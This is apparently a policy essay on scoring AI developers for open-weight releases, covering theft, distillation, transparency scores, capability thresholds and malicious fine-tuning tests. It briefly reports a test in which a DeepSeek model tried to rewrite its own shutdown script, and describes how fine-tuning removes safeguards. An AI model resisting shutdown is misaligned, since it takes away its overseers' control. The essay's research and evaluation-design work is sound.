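Imperfect safeguards can still prevent a lot of harm. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service, where it filtered requests and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got past some of the filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake intimate images of particular people on a large scale. Stability AI published the weights of the first Stable Diffusion four months after DALL-E 2, and people did use models built from it to make such images on a large scale.

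This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights, because OpenAI had also filtered explicit images out of its training data, while Stability AI had used a poorly curated dataset. Grok mass-produced sexualized images even though it is a closed chatbot, so keeping a model closed evidently does little good if the company doesn't restrict what people make with it.

These failures are a good reason not to give a developer marks merely for keeping its weights private, but a weaker reason to treat a release like a service. In the example, the service remains better than immediate release as long as withdrawing it prevents more than 10 of the 150 points of harm. But a developer has to notice the danger before it can withdraw the service, so a company that doesn't monitor its service gets little of this advantage.

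### Stolen weights

If thieves take a closed model's weights and spread them, the public faces the same danger as after a release. Stein-Perlman was more worried about this than about misuse through a company's service. He thought Google DeepMind's security was credible but inadequate for the models it had, and he found xAI's claim that it could keep out criminals very implausible. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organized crime, but its standard did not cover many insiders. He also described a risk that the companies avoided discussing, which is that extremists could get the weights from a sophisticated thief who sells, publishes or poorly guards them.

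The risk of theft weakens the case for waiting to release a model more than the case for offering it as a service. While a developer holds a model back, the public gets no benefit from it, but thieves can still take it. In the example, waiting is better than releasing only if the chance of theft is below about 27%. Offering a service is better than releasing until that chance reaches about 92%, partly because people benefit from the service in the meantime.

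There are no good public figures for how likely theft is, so this reply is hard to weigh exactly. It is strongest against companies with poor security and has very little force against those with good security. A rater who marks a developer down for publishing a dangerous model should also mark down one that leaves an equally dangerous model badly guarded, though usually by less, because even a likely theft is less certain than publication.

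### Copying and catching up

A rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, and then publish the result. Distillation is slower than downloading published weights and copies less of the model. The rival has to collect the answers and pay for the training, and it can't easily copy what the closed model refuses to say. Published weights give a rival the whole model at once and let it generate as many answers as it likes, so distillation doesn't make closed and open models equivalent.

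Scorecards that check only whether a company publishes weights itself can miss other ways it helps make its model's abilities public. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that leading closed developers consider selling distillation rights to American open-weight companies, so that safer American models can compete with Chinese ones. A company that did this would help make some of its model's abilities public while appearing to have released nothing. A rater could ask about such deals and which abilities they cover.

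The strongest reply to the argument for waiting is that similar open models will arrive within months anyway. In the last row of the table, releasing now beats waiting even at a 10% chance of danger, and the break-even point rises from about 7% to about 15%. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, so withholding a model for a year might prevent very little harm.

But a developer rarely needs that long to test a model. If a conclusive test takes a fifth of a period, the developer loses 2 of its 20 points, and waiting yields 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is better than immediate release in every row of the table. The prospect of a rival's release is therefore a reason to test quickly rather than skip testing.

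The reply is much stronger when an equally dangerous model is already public, because there is then much less reason for a deduction. The developer still has to test its own model to know that the public one is equally dangerous.

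## Crediting openness for transparency and outside research

Defenders of open weights argue that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine a model instead of relying on the developer's claims. If they are right, a scorecard that only deducts marks for a release ignores a safety benefit. But a developer can publish weights with hardly any documentation, and the weights contain only some of what outsiders need to check the developer's work.

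### The case for openness

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) argues that openness lets independent people scrutinize models, lets many groups build safeguards without waiting for one company, and gives people from different cultures a say in what counts as harm. The paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 AI experts and practitioners. It also compares open models to hacking tools, citing staff at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who wrote that most security experts think publishing such tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The comparison works less well for a model that gives attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere.

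Some of the paper's authors worked for Meta, Mistral or Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, but the paper acknowledges the difficulties openly. Most closed models come with some safety filters, whereas a business that uses an open model often has to assemble its own from tools that don't work well together. Much of the safety benefit therefore depends on what other people do after the release.

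The credit also depends on what the developer publishes. *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024), which summarizes an earlier meeting in the same series, lists what outsiders can do with each part of an AI system.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Finished weights | Study the model's inner workings, adapt it, test how well its safety training holds up |
| Weights saved at intervals during training | Study how the model changes as it trains |
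| Training data | Look for bias, hate speech and low-quality material |
| Human ratings of the model's answers | See which behavior the developer rewarded |
| Test questions and prompts | Repeat the developer's tests and find gaps in them |

An ordinary open-weight release covers only the first row. Landay of Stanford HAI points out that researchers who have only the weights cannot study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions.

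### Transparency scores of open and closed developers

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies that publish weights also disclose more. They scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators: 34 on the resources that went into the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power; 30 on the model and its release; and 36 on its use and effects. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

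One indicator measures whether the weights are public. Others cover whether the company discloses the stages of its release, the level of risk it would consider unacceptable, and its protections against theft of the weights.

| Company | Flagship weights | Main customers | Who prepared the company's report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Published | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Closed | Businesses | Company | 72 |
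| AI21 Labs | Published | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Closed | Both | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Closed | Both | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Published | Both | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Published | Consumers | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Published | Both | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Closed | Both | Index team | 18 |
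| Midjourney | Closed | Consumers | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | Both | Index team | 14 |

(Mistral's flagship at the time was the closed Medium 3.)

The five open developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed ones 34.9. The open developers also averaged higher in all three groups of indicators. Yet DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, probably the best-known open developers of 2025, all finished in the bottom half, and the median score was lower for open developers (32) than for closed ones (37). Excluding IBM shrinks the gap between the averages from 15 points to 4, and also excluding Writer, the top closed developer, widens it again to 9. The result depends too heavily on one or two companies to support a general rule about open weights.

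Wan and colleagues acknowledge that openness correlates with transparency but does not guarantee it. The companies differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Business customers may ask for more information than consumers do, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. Among the four companies that sell mainly to businesses, the open developers averaged 80.5 and the closed ones 55.5. Among the other nine, the averages were nearly the same, at 29.7 for open developers and 28 for closed ones. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because their reports disclosed information that outsiders could not have found.

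Changes over time don't settle the matter either. Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024, when the team assessed an open model, to 18 in 2025, when it assessed a closed one. But Meta's score also fell, from 60 to 31, even though it published its weights in both years. Wan and colleagues had also replaced or changed most of the indicators between the two years, so neither drop reflects only a change in conduct.

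Scores on individual topics are more useful to someone writing a rubric. The next table shows the share of available points that three groups of companies earned.

| Topic | IBM and AI21 Labs (open) | DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (open) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 88% | 75% | 8% |
| Computing power used | 61% | 26% | 4% |
| How the company acquired its data | 96% | 22% | 22% |
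| Risks and risk testing | 80% | 13% | 47% |
| Safeguards for the model | 70% | 7% | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 86% | 10% | 57% |

Publishing a model's weights almost always reveals its size and design, which helps explain why all five open developers did well in the first row. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclosed far less than the three closed companies about risks, safeguards and monitoring, and no more than them about how they acquired their data. A rater who treated public weights as a sign of transparency would therefore give these companies credit on the topics where they disclosed least. Raters can check what each company has disclosed directly instead of inferring it from the weights.

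### Research that needed the weights

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. In representation engineering, for example, researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. François and colleagues report that this improved results by 18% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They also cite Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google researchers published for breaking down the internal activity of the open-weight Gemma 2 models into parts that people may be able to interpret. They expect Gemma Scope to help safety research in the long term, but have not yet shown that it does.

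Gemma isn't Google's flagship, so at least some of this research doesn't require a company to release its best model. Smaller models are an imperfect substitute, since some behavior may appear only in large ones. Still, being able to study them weakens the claim that a company must publish a dangerous flagship for research.

Researchers also need weights to study how easily people can remove safeguards. For example, the paper that questioned the *Deep Ignorance* result rearranged a model's weights and then retrained it, which nobody can do through a chat window. This work is valuable, but it partly concerns a problem that open release creates, so a developer shouldn't get much credit for making the work possible.

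A less obvious advantage is that downloaded weights stay the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on identifying prime numbers. Performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the study. Because a developer can't recall open weights, even dangerous ones, researchers can still use them to check each other's work years later.

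Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is enough to show that a model can do something at least once. They consider closed models adequate only in principle for measuring or comparing performance, because the company may change the model or add hidden instructions and filters. Closed models are no use for studying internal mechanisms. Open weights are sometimes enough for that, but a researcher who wants to know where a mechanism came from may also need the training data or code.

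### What researchers can do with a closed model

Closed developers can give researchers much more than chat access, but they rarely do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how deeply testers can examine a model, how much the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Apollo Research, a testing organization, and the UK AI Security Institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access is usually at the developer's discretion and is still "highly limited" for a model's internals.

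| | Usual access to a closed model | Fullest access that Charnock and colleagues describe | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can examine | Questions and answers | Internal activity, and the effects of fine-tuning | The same, on their own machines |
| What the company tells them | Little | Training data, safeguards and its own test results | Whatever it has published |
| Time | Days | More than 20 working days | Unlimited, but only after release |
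| Who decides who gets access | The company | The company | Nobody, though testers need suitable hardware |

The last row contains the best argument for public weights. A company is unlikely to invite its harshest critics to test a model, but it can't stop them from downloading one. However, they can't download the model until it's released, so if they find a serious danger, the company can only warn people. When outsiders find a danger in a closed model before launch, the company can still delay or cancel the launch.

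Some options fall between open and closed weights. For models that exceed a safety threshold but would be useful to science, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download them. They also suggest controlled environments where researchers can work with a model without getting the weights. Either would provide some of the research benefit with less risk of misuse, though whoever runs the scheme can still turn critics away. Charnock and colleagues accept that deep access can lead to leaks but think companies can manage this with precautions other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of what testers do.

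### Private hosting and concentrated power

Other arguments for openness have less to do with checking whether a model is safe. Tse and colleagues note that organizations can run open models where sensitive data must stay on their own premises or where the internet is unreliable. François and colleagues add that a business running its own copy avoids unexpected updates. These are real benefits, and the AI Safety Index already credits private hosting under User Privacy. But a closed developer can also protect privacy to some extent, such as by not training on customers' conversations. A rater who cares about privacy should score how well each company protects it and count private hosting as one way to do so.

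Landay makes a broader argument about power, warning that if a few companies control the best models, they decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models reflect. Customers also find it harder to leave as a company accumulates more of their data. He sees the US order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline as a preview of how governments could use access to AI as a bargaining chip. Mistral made a similar argument when it objected to its score. The concern is not limited to businesses that sell open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could enable serious misuse if released openly, while others could concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

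It is much harder to say how much a particular release spreads power. Only a few companies can afford to train leading models, and they can stop publishing them, as Meta did with its flagship. Landay himself says that if "open" only means "downloadable", the result is "Same concentration of power, different flag." Tse and colleagues point out that when many products rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all the products that use it.

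If a company says that its release adds little risk because people can already download similar models, then by the same reasoning the release also adds little to the spread of power. A model that greatly expands what ordinary people can do will usually also expand what criminals can do. The benefit and the danger are therefore both largest for the models that a threshold penalty would apply to.

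### Public goods that are not safety practices

An obvious objection to crediting any of this is that a safety score should measure safety, not a company's other good works. A drug company that gives away a medicine deserves praise, but its generosity doesn't show that the medicine is safe. Even Tse and colleagues, who list the benefits of openness, say these don't determine whether a developer should release a given model.

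The objection doesn't rule out credit for every benefit of openness. Outside scrutiny belongs in a safety score because it makes people more likely to notice a danger before it causes harm. Limiting concentrated power belongs there too if the rater counts domination by a company or government among the harms of AI. In that case, the rater should ask every company what limits it accepts on its own power, since publishing weights is only one such limit.

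The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Under a threshold penalty, such models lose no marks, so their developers don't need a bonus to offset a deduction.

### How the same weights can earn credit twice

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which explains Meta's points in the 2025 transparency index, shows how easily double counting happens. Meta got one point for publishing its weights and another, under an indicator about free credits for researchers, for explaining that it gave none because anyone could download the model. The second point is reasonable in an index of disclosure, which also gives it to closed companies that say they offer no credits, but a safety score that awarded both points would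 reward the same release twice.

Meta also argued that it deserved a point for disclosing how much computing power its model needs to run, because any developer with the weights could measure this. The scorers refused, since Meta had not disclosed the figure. They also refused a point for special access, because Meta had not said who received it. Raters should be similarly strict and credit a company only for what it has done itself.

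Double counting can also cancel a penalty by accident. In the Future of Life Institute's Index, support for outside safety research is one of four indicators under Existential Safety. With equal weighting, moving from an F to an A on it would add 4.0 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.17, to the overall score, more than twice the effect of the fine-tuning indicator. If reviewers treated public weights as full support for research, releasing them would raise a company's score even after the fine-tuning penalty. The open developers' F grades in that domain suggest this hasn't happened yet.

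### Scoring the practice and capping the credit

A rater can avoid this by naming the practices that deserve credit, scoring them the same way for open and closed developers, and capping the total. The scheme below would cap it at 6 points in a 100-point rubric.

| Practice | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The company explains how it trained the model and reports its risk tests | It also publishes what others need to repeat those tests |
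| Data disclosure | It describes its main data sources and what it filtered out | It also lets independent researchers examine the data |
| Research access | Outsiders can study a fixed version for years and publish what they find | Independent testers also get deep access before release, with enough time to affect the decision |

Public weights would usually earn the first point for research access. A closed developer could also earn it by keeping old versions available, although Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that guaranteed this. The second point depends on what happens before release, so an open developer would also have to invite testers to earn it.

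| Invented developer | Documentation | Data | Research access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights and little else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Closed, with repeatable tests, lasting access and early outside testing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Publishes weights, data and repeatable tests, and invites early testing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Closed, and discloses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rubric instead gave 2 points for public weights under each of transparency, research and privacy, the first developer would also get 6 points without documenting anything. If the rater overlooks an overlap like this, the cap limits the resulting error in the score.

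The rubric should credit safeguards for open models under safeguards rather than openness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust ones. That is a good reason to reward the work, but crediting it under openness as well would again count it twice.

### Offsetting a penalty or publishing a separate score

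Suppose the rubric deducts 10 points for releasing a dangerous model. If credit for openness is capped at 6 points, even the most transparent developer would lose 4 points overall. If openness could earn 15 points, the same developer would gain 5. Supporters of offsetting can reply that any sensible decision weighs benefits against risks, but the people who benefit from good documentation are mostly not the people whom misuse would harm. A thorough account of the training data, for example, doesn't help the patients of a hospital that a criminal has used the model to attack.

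Documentation and early testing should still earn credit when a model is dangerous, since they help others understand and respond to the danger. Awarding a point for research access through a public download is harder to justify above the threshold, because the developer could have given researchers access through one of the restricted routes that Özcan and colleagues describe. A rater could withhold that point, and should also give no credit for publishing hazardous training data.

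The remaining benefits fit better in a separate openness score, and several groups already have ways to produce one. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. A closed model with an unrestricted API gets 2 points for access, while open weights with the freest license get 6 for access and license together. If neither developer discloses anything else, their scores are 11 and 33. Open weights alone therefore earn at most a third of the points, and the index reserves the rest for data and methods.

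Other groups assess several aspects of openness instead of giving it a single number. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the European Open Source AI Index, record 15 features of each model, grouped under availability, documentation and access. They call weights "the most inscrutable component" of Meta's Llama models, which Meta promoted as open source. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three tiers based on which of 17 components their developers release and under what licenses. Stanford HAI wants developers to meet the framework's top tier, which requires them to release much more than weights.

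A separate openness score lets readers see when a company is very open but not very safe, without the rater having to decide how much openness makes up for poor safety. It can also cover matters such as commercial licensing, which affect a model's usefulness but have little to do with its safety. Journalists and customers may still quote only the safety score, so the publisher should print the two side by side. If the publisher combines them into one ranking, it should first remove the 6 points for transparency and research from the safety score, so that the same documentation isn't counted twice.

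## Writing a penalty that applies only above a capability level

Under a threshold penalty, a developer loses marks only if it publishes the weights of a model that exceeds a stated level of danger. Whoever writes the rule has to specify which dangers count, what the level is, who measures it and what state the model is in during the test. Developers and governments face the same choices when they decide which models the public may download, so a scorecard can borrow from their rules.

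### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding whether to release a model's weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, reported that the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set conditions for its strongest models. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI, and places the model in one of three tiers in each area.

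| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Its ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | A "red-line" analysis, mitigations that preferably still work after release, tests without the service's filters, and approval from the company's ethics committee |
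| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

The red lines mark dangers that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. They follow a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where a model runs, where the threat comes from and what the model makes possible. DeepSeek uses the comparison with other models to decide how closely to examine a release, and for the most capable models it uses the red lines to decide whether the release can go ahead.

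DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网 based on copies other people had saved. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it. A rater has little reason to give marks for it until DeepSeek republishes it or visibly follows it in a release, but its design is still useful to anyone drafting a similar rule.

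### Which dangers count

A short list of dangers is easier to test for. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, proposes banning the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. DeepSeek's list adds manipulation and loss of control, and it is harder to define what would count as failing a test for those.

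Neither list includes the sexual images that people made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A rater who copies a list of possible catastrophes will deduct nothing for one of the best-documented harms of open weights. That omission makes sense in a scorecard about catastrophic risk. A scorecard that also grades current harms, as the AI Safety Index does, needs a separate level for this harm.

Each danger should have its own capability level, and passing any one of them should be enough for a deduction, because a model that is mediocre on average can still be the best available at hacking. 赵 (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek does not use a model's overall ranking to set its tier.

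### Where to put the level

The AI Safety Index in effect sets the threshold at a developer's own flagship model. This requires no testing, but it can exempt the more dangerous of two models from the penalty. A threshold can also depend on what other developers have published, or on a fixed description of what a model can do.

The table applies four possible thresholds to Kimi K3's hacking ability to show how much the choice matters. It compares the model's actual release in July 2026 with a hypothetical one in December, after Moonshot had published the stronger K3.1 Pro.

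| Line | K3 published in July | K3 published in December |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own flagship | Over | Under, because K3.1 Pro is stronger |
| The strongest open model | Over, because it beat GLM-5.2 | Under, because K3.1 Pro is stronger |
| The leading closed models | Under | Under |
| Able to take over a small, undefended company network | Over, in one of ten attempts | Over |

In DeepSeek's terms, K3's hacking ability would have put it in L2 in July and L1 in December, even though the model would not have changed. Because of this baseline problem, a company whose model is slightly better than any open one could wait for a rival to publish something stronger, then release its own under the ordinary procedure.

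A fixed line avoids this. *Red Lines*, a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for judging risk by what Chinese systems can do and not only by how far behind they are. But someone has to describe the danger precisely enough to test whether a model has reached it.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework shows how hard it is to word such a threshold. In version 1.1, a model was "high" risk if it gave significant help toward a catastrophe and "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one. The word "uniquely" makes the rating depend on other models again, because a model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe if another model has the same ability.

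More usefully, Meta's framework bases release decisions on the risk that remains after safeguards. A high-risk model can't be released until safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate". For published weights, only safeguards that users can't remove would count, which would exclude most of those Meta relied on for the closed Muse Spark. A rule about remaining risk is therefore stricter for open weights even if it doesn't mention them.

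The EU's AI Act uses a threshold that is much easier to check, the amount of computing used in training. The Act exempts providers of models under free and open-source licenses from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". It presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, whether open or closed, must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

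The safety chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how providers can meet these duties. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor published weights.

But computing power measures the effort that went into a model, and a small model with specialized training can be more dangerous than a large general one. Özcan and colleagues consider a model's size an imperfect but useful guide, and point out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A computing threshold is too crude to decide the deduction in a scorecard, and works best as the point above which a developer must publish safety tests, whatever their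 results.

China has not settled on a threshold for restricting open releases. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation, which Cheung and Wang summarize. Developers of basic open technology would only have to register it. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Commerce Ministry officials have discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, but none of this is law.

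In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) doubts that a model's capability alone would make Beijing intervene. To do more harm with a new open model, an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. Webster thinks Beijing will restrict releases only when the security risks it can't reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

Such a rule would protect the state's interests as well as the public's. A developer whose government forbids a release avoids a deduction because nobody can download the model, but it should not earn marks for good judgment.

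A scorecard should therefore use a fixed capability threshold to decide whether a deduction can apply, and a comparison with existing models to decide how large it is. A developer whose best model falls below the threshold could release its weights without losing points, and a dangerous model would not become acceptable just because a competitor had also released one.

### Who measures it

Developers can test a model before anyone else, but they also gain from a low result. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management, product and operations as well as the safety, legal, policy and model teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. That should help, although both groups still work for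 a company that wants to release its models.

Özcan and colleagues would give government AI safety institutes a larger role, including developing the thresholds and testing methods. A developer could support a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model meets a standard. The more safety the developer had demonstrated, the more open the model could be. They admit that the institutes have different priorities, with Britain's focused on advanced models and Singapore's more on particular applications.

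The tests of Kimi K3 show that institutes can examine an open model before its weights are released, but they may have little time. Moonshot uploaded the weights only 11 days after launching the model. *Red Lines* recommends that the US Commerce Department publish assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release. That would be too late to prevent downloads but soon enough to use in a scorecard, which might come out months later.

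Few scorecard teams can run such tests themselves, but they can give the most weight to results from outsiders who had good access to the model, less to a developer's results that outsiders have reviewed, and the least to results that nobody outside the developer has seen. The Future of Life Institute already rewarded something similar in its 2026 Index, where OpenAI led in Risk Assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers.

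### Testing what users could turn the model into

Test results can differ greatly depending on whether a tester examines a model behind its service's filters, as bare weights, or after training it to do harm. Concordia AI recently tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 40% of the time without the service's filters and 12% of the time with them. Only the 40% figure is relevant to someone who downloads the weights, because the filters are part of the service.

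DeepSeek's policy requires tests without the hosted service's filters before any open-weight release. This is better than testing only the hosted service, but the press accounts do not mention testing after hostile fine-tuning, which can remove a model's trained refusals. A model tested with its refusals intact may seem much safer than a modified version that someone else posts a week later.

OpenAI went further before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with dangerous requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker must break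 into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They called this method malicious fine-tuning.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" level in both areas. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss without that training. The same training would probably have improved the other models too, so the comparison, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss would add.

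Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The comparison with the "High" level was an absolute test, and the comparison with other open models was a relative one. Both favored release, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them. A scorecard needs a rule, set in advance, for cases where the two tests conflict. For example, the deduction could shrink if equally dangerous weights are already public.

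Özcan and colleagues commented on the plan in July 2025, after OpenAI delayed the release for safety reasons but before it published any results. They thought the tests might set an important precedent, but objected that the effort was voluntary, relied on OpenAI's own framework, and had no outside oversight. OpenAI later had three independent groups review the method and adopted many of their suggestions, which partly answers the last objection. But the reviewers had no power to stop the release, and OpenAI still decided what "High" meant and whether gpt-oss had reached it.

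The study also covered only two areas and used only the training methods OpenAI had at the time. It shows what a very capable team could do with the model in 2025, and later teams may do better. But most criminals could not match OpenAI's researchers, so a rater who always assumes an attacker who could will overestimate some risks.

Small developers can't afford a study like this for every release. A scorecard could instead set a budget for the test. For example, it could use the best result that a competent team can get with $50,000 of computing and publicly available data. Developers could hire outsiders to do the work, and raters could compare the results more easily than if each company decided for itself how hard to try.

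A tester also has to decide how much a model's tendencies matter. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that can but tends not to. For deliberate misuse, a model's tendencies should count for little once the weights are public, because users can train the model to comply. They matter more for loss of control, where the harm may be something no user wanted.

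### How much margin to leave

Even a good test only estimates what a model could do on the day of the test. METR's *Safety Security Framework* calls for safety margins because measurements are uncertain. A model with open weights needs an additional margin because other people will keep improving it with better training data and tools.

A model stays below the danger level if its test result, an allowance for error, and the improvement that others will probably achieve add up to less than that level. Suppose the danger level is 60, the model scores 45, and the error allowance is 6. That leaves 9 points for improvement. If users add a point a month, the model reaches the danger level after nine months.

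Whether that is acceptable depends on how long attackers will want this model. If a stronger open model replaces it after six months, the total is 45 + 6 + 6 = 57, and the model passes. If it remains the best available for a year, the total is 63, and it fails. Nobody knows when the next strong model will be released, so a cautious rater would use the longer period.

Raters can set g by retesting last year's open models with this year's tools. If those models now score 10 points higher than they did at release, a margin of 2 for the next model is too small. DeepSeek's policy requires a margin for L3 models but gives no figure. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgment and has not promised to publish its full analyses. A rater would therefore know that DeepSeek considered the margin wide enough without knowing its size.

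The lag between open and closed models may help developers set a margin. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give those behind them time to change course. A developer whose open model is about to match a six-month-old closed one can look at what people have done with the closed model. This works only if the closed model's developer discloses what went wrong, and the open model's developer would still learn little about attacks that the closed model's filters prevented.

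### When nobody has published a test

If no test has been published, a rater can make a provisional deduction when the model is close to the best open one, as when evidence of marginal risk is missing. The rule also has to cover tests that a developer ran but kept secret. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a newspaper report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the scope nor the timing of the evaluation was public. Experts cited in the article say the Chinese authorities watch for threats from AI, which leads companies to keep quiet about risks to avoid eroding market confidence.

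A rater could give marks for an unpublished test if an independent institute that had seen the results in confidence confirmed it, but not based on a rumor. The institute would need to state only which dangers the developer tested for, when, whether the test included hostile fine-tuning, and what it concluded. The developer could then earn the marks without publishing details that might help attackers or unsettle the market.

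A safety framework doesn't replace a test either. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. A rater could have credited Meta for the framework but should have treated Llama 4 as untested.

DeepSeek's policy suggests a reasonable minimum. According to 程, it requires each model card to confirm that the company has evaluated the model, list the areas covered, summarize the results (including outside ones), and give the reasons for release. A scorecard could require the same even of developers whose models are probably harmless. Transformer argues that models will cross a dangerous threshold at some point, and that it is critical to notice this before publishing the weights. A company that tests only the models it already considers dangerous could easily miss when one crosses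 that threshold.

### A cliff at the line

Suppose a developer loses 10 points as soon as its model reaches a danger level of 60. A developer whose model scores 61 loses all 10 points and one whose model scores 59 loses none, although repeating the test might reverse the order of the two scores. A rater should suspect this problem if many published models score just below the threshold, or if repeating a test often changes whether a deduction applies.

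A gradual deduction reduces the problem. If it starts at a capability score of 50 and reaches the full 10 points at 70, a model that scores x in between loses 10 × (x − 50) ÷ 20. The two models then lose 4.5 and 5.5 points. But some models below 60 now lose points too, so the starting score has to be high enough to exclude clearly harmless ones.

### Tests too weak to find the danger

A developer can keep a model's measured capability below the threshold by not testing it thoroughly. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a developer that ran the test once would have had a 90% chance of reporting that the model couldn't do it. Even ten attempts would have produced at least one success only about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

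The clearest sign of weak testing is that outsiders soon get much better results than the developer did. Before outside results exist, a rater can look for reports that omit the number of attempts, the tools the model had or whether anyone fine-tuned it.

A scorecard should require those details. If a credible outside result later exceeds the developer's by more than the stated margin, the rater should score the release on the outside result and deduct marks separately for the testing. Otherwise, a company could test badly, release the weights, and at worst lose the same marks as a company that was honest about the danger from the start.

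### Evaluators who disagree

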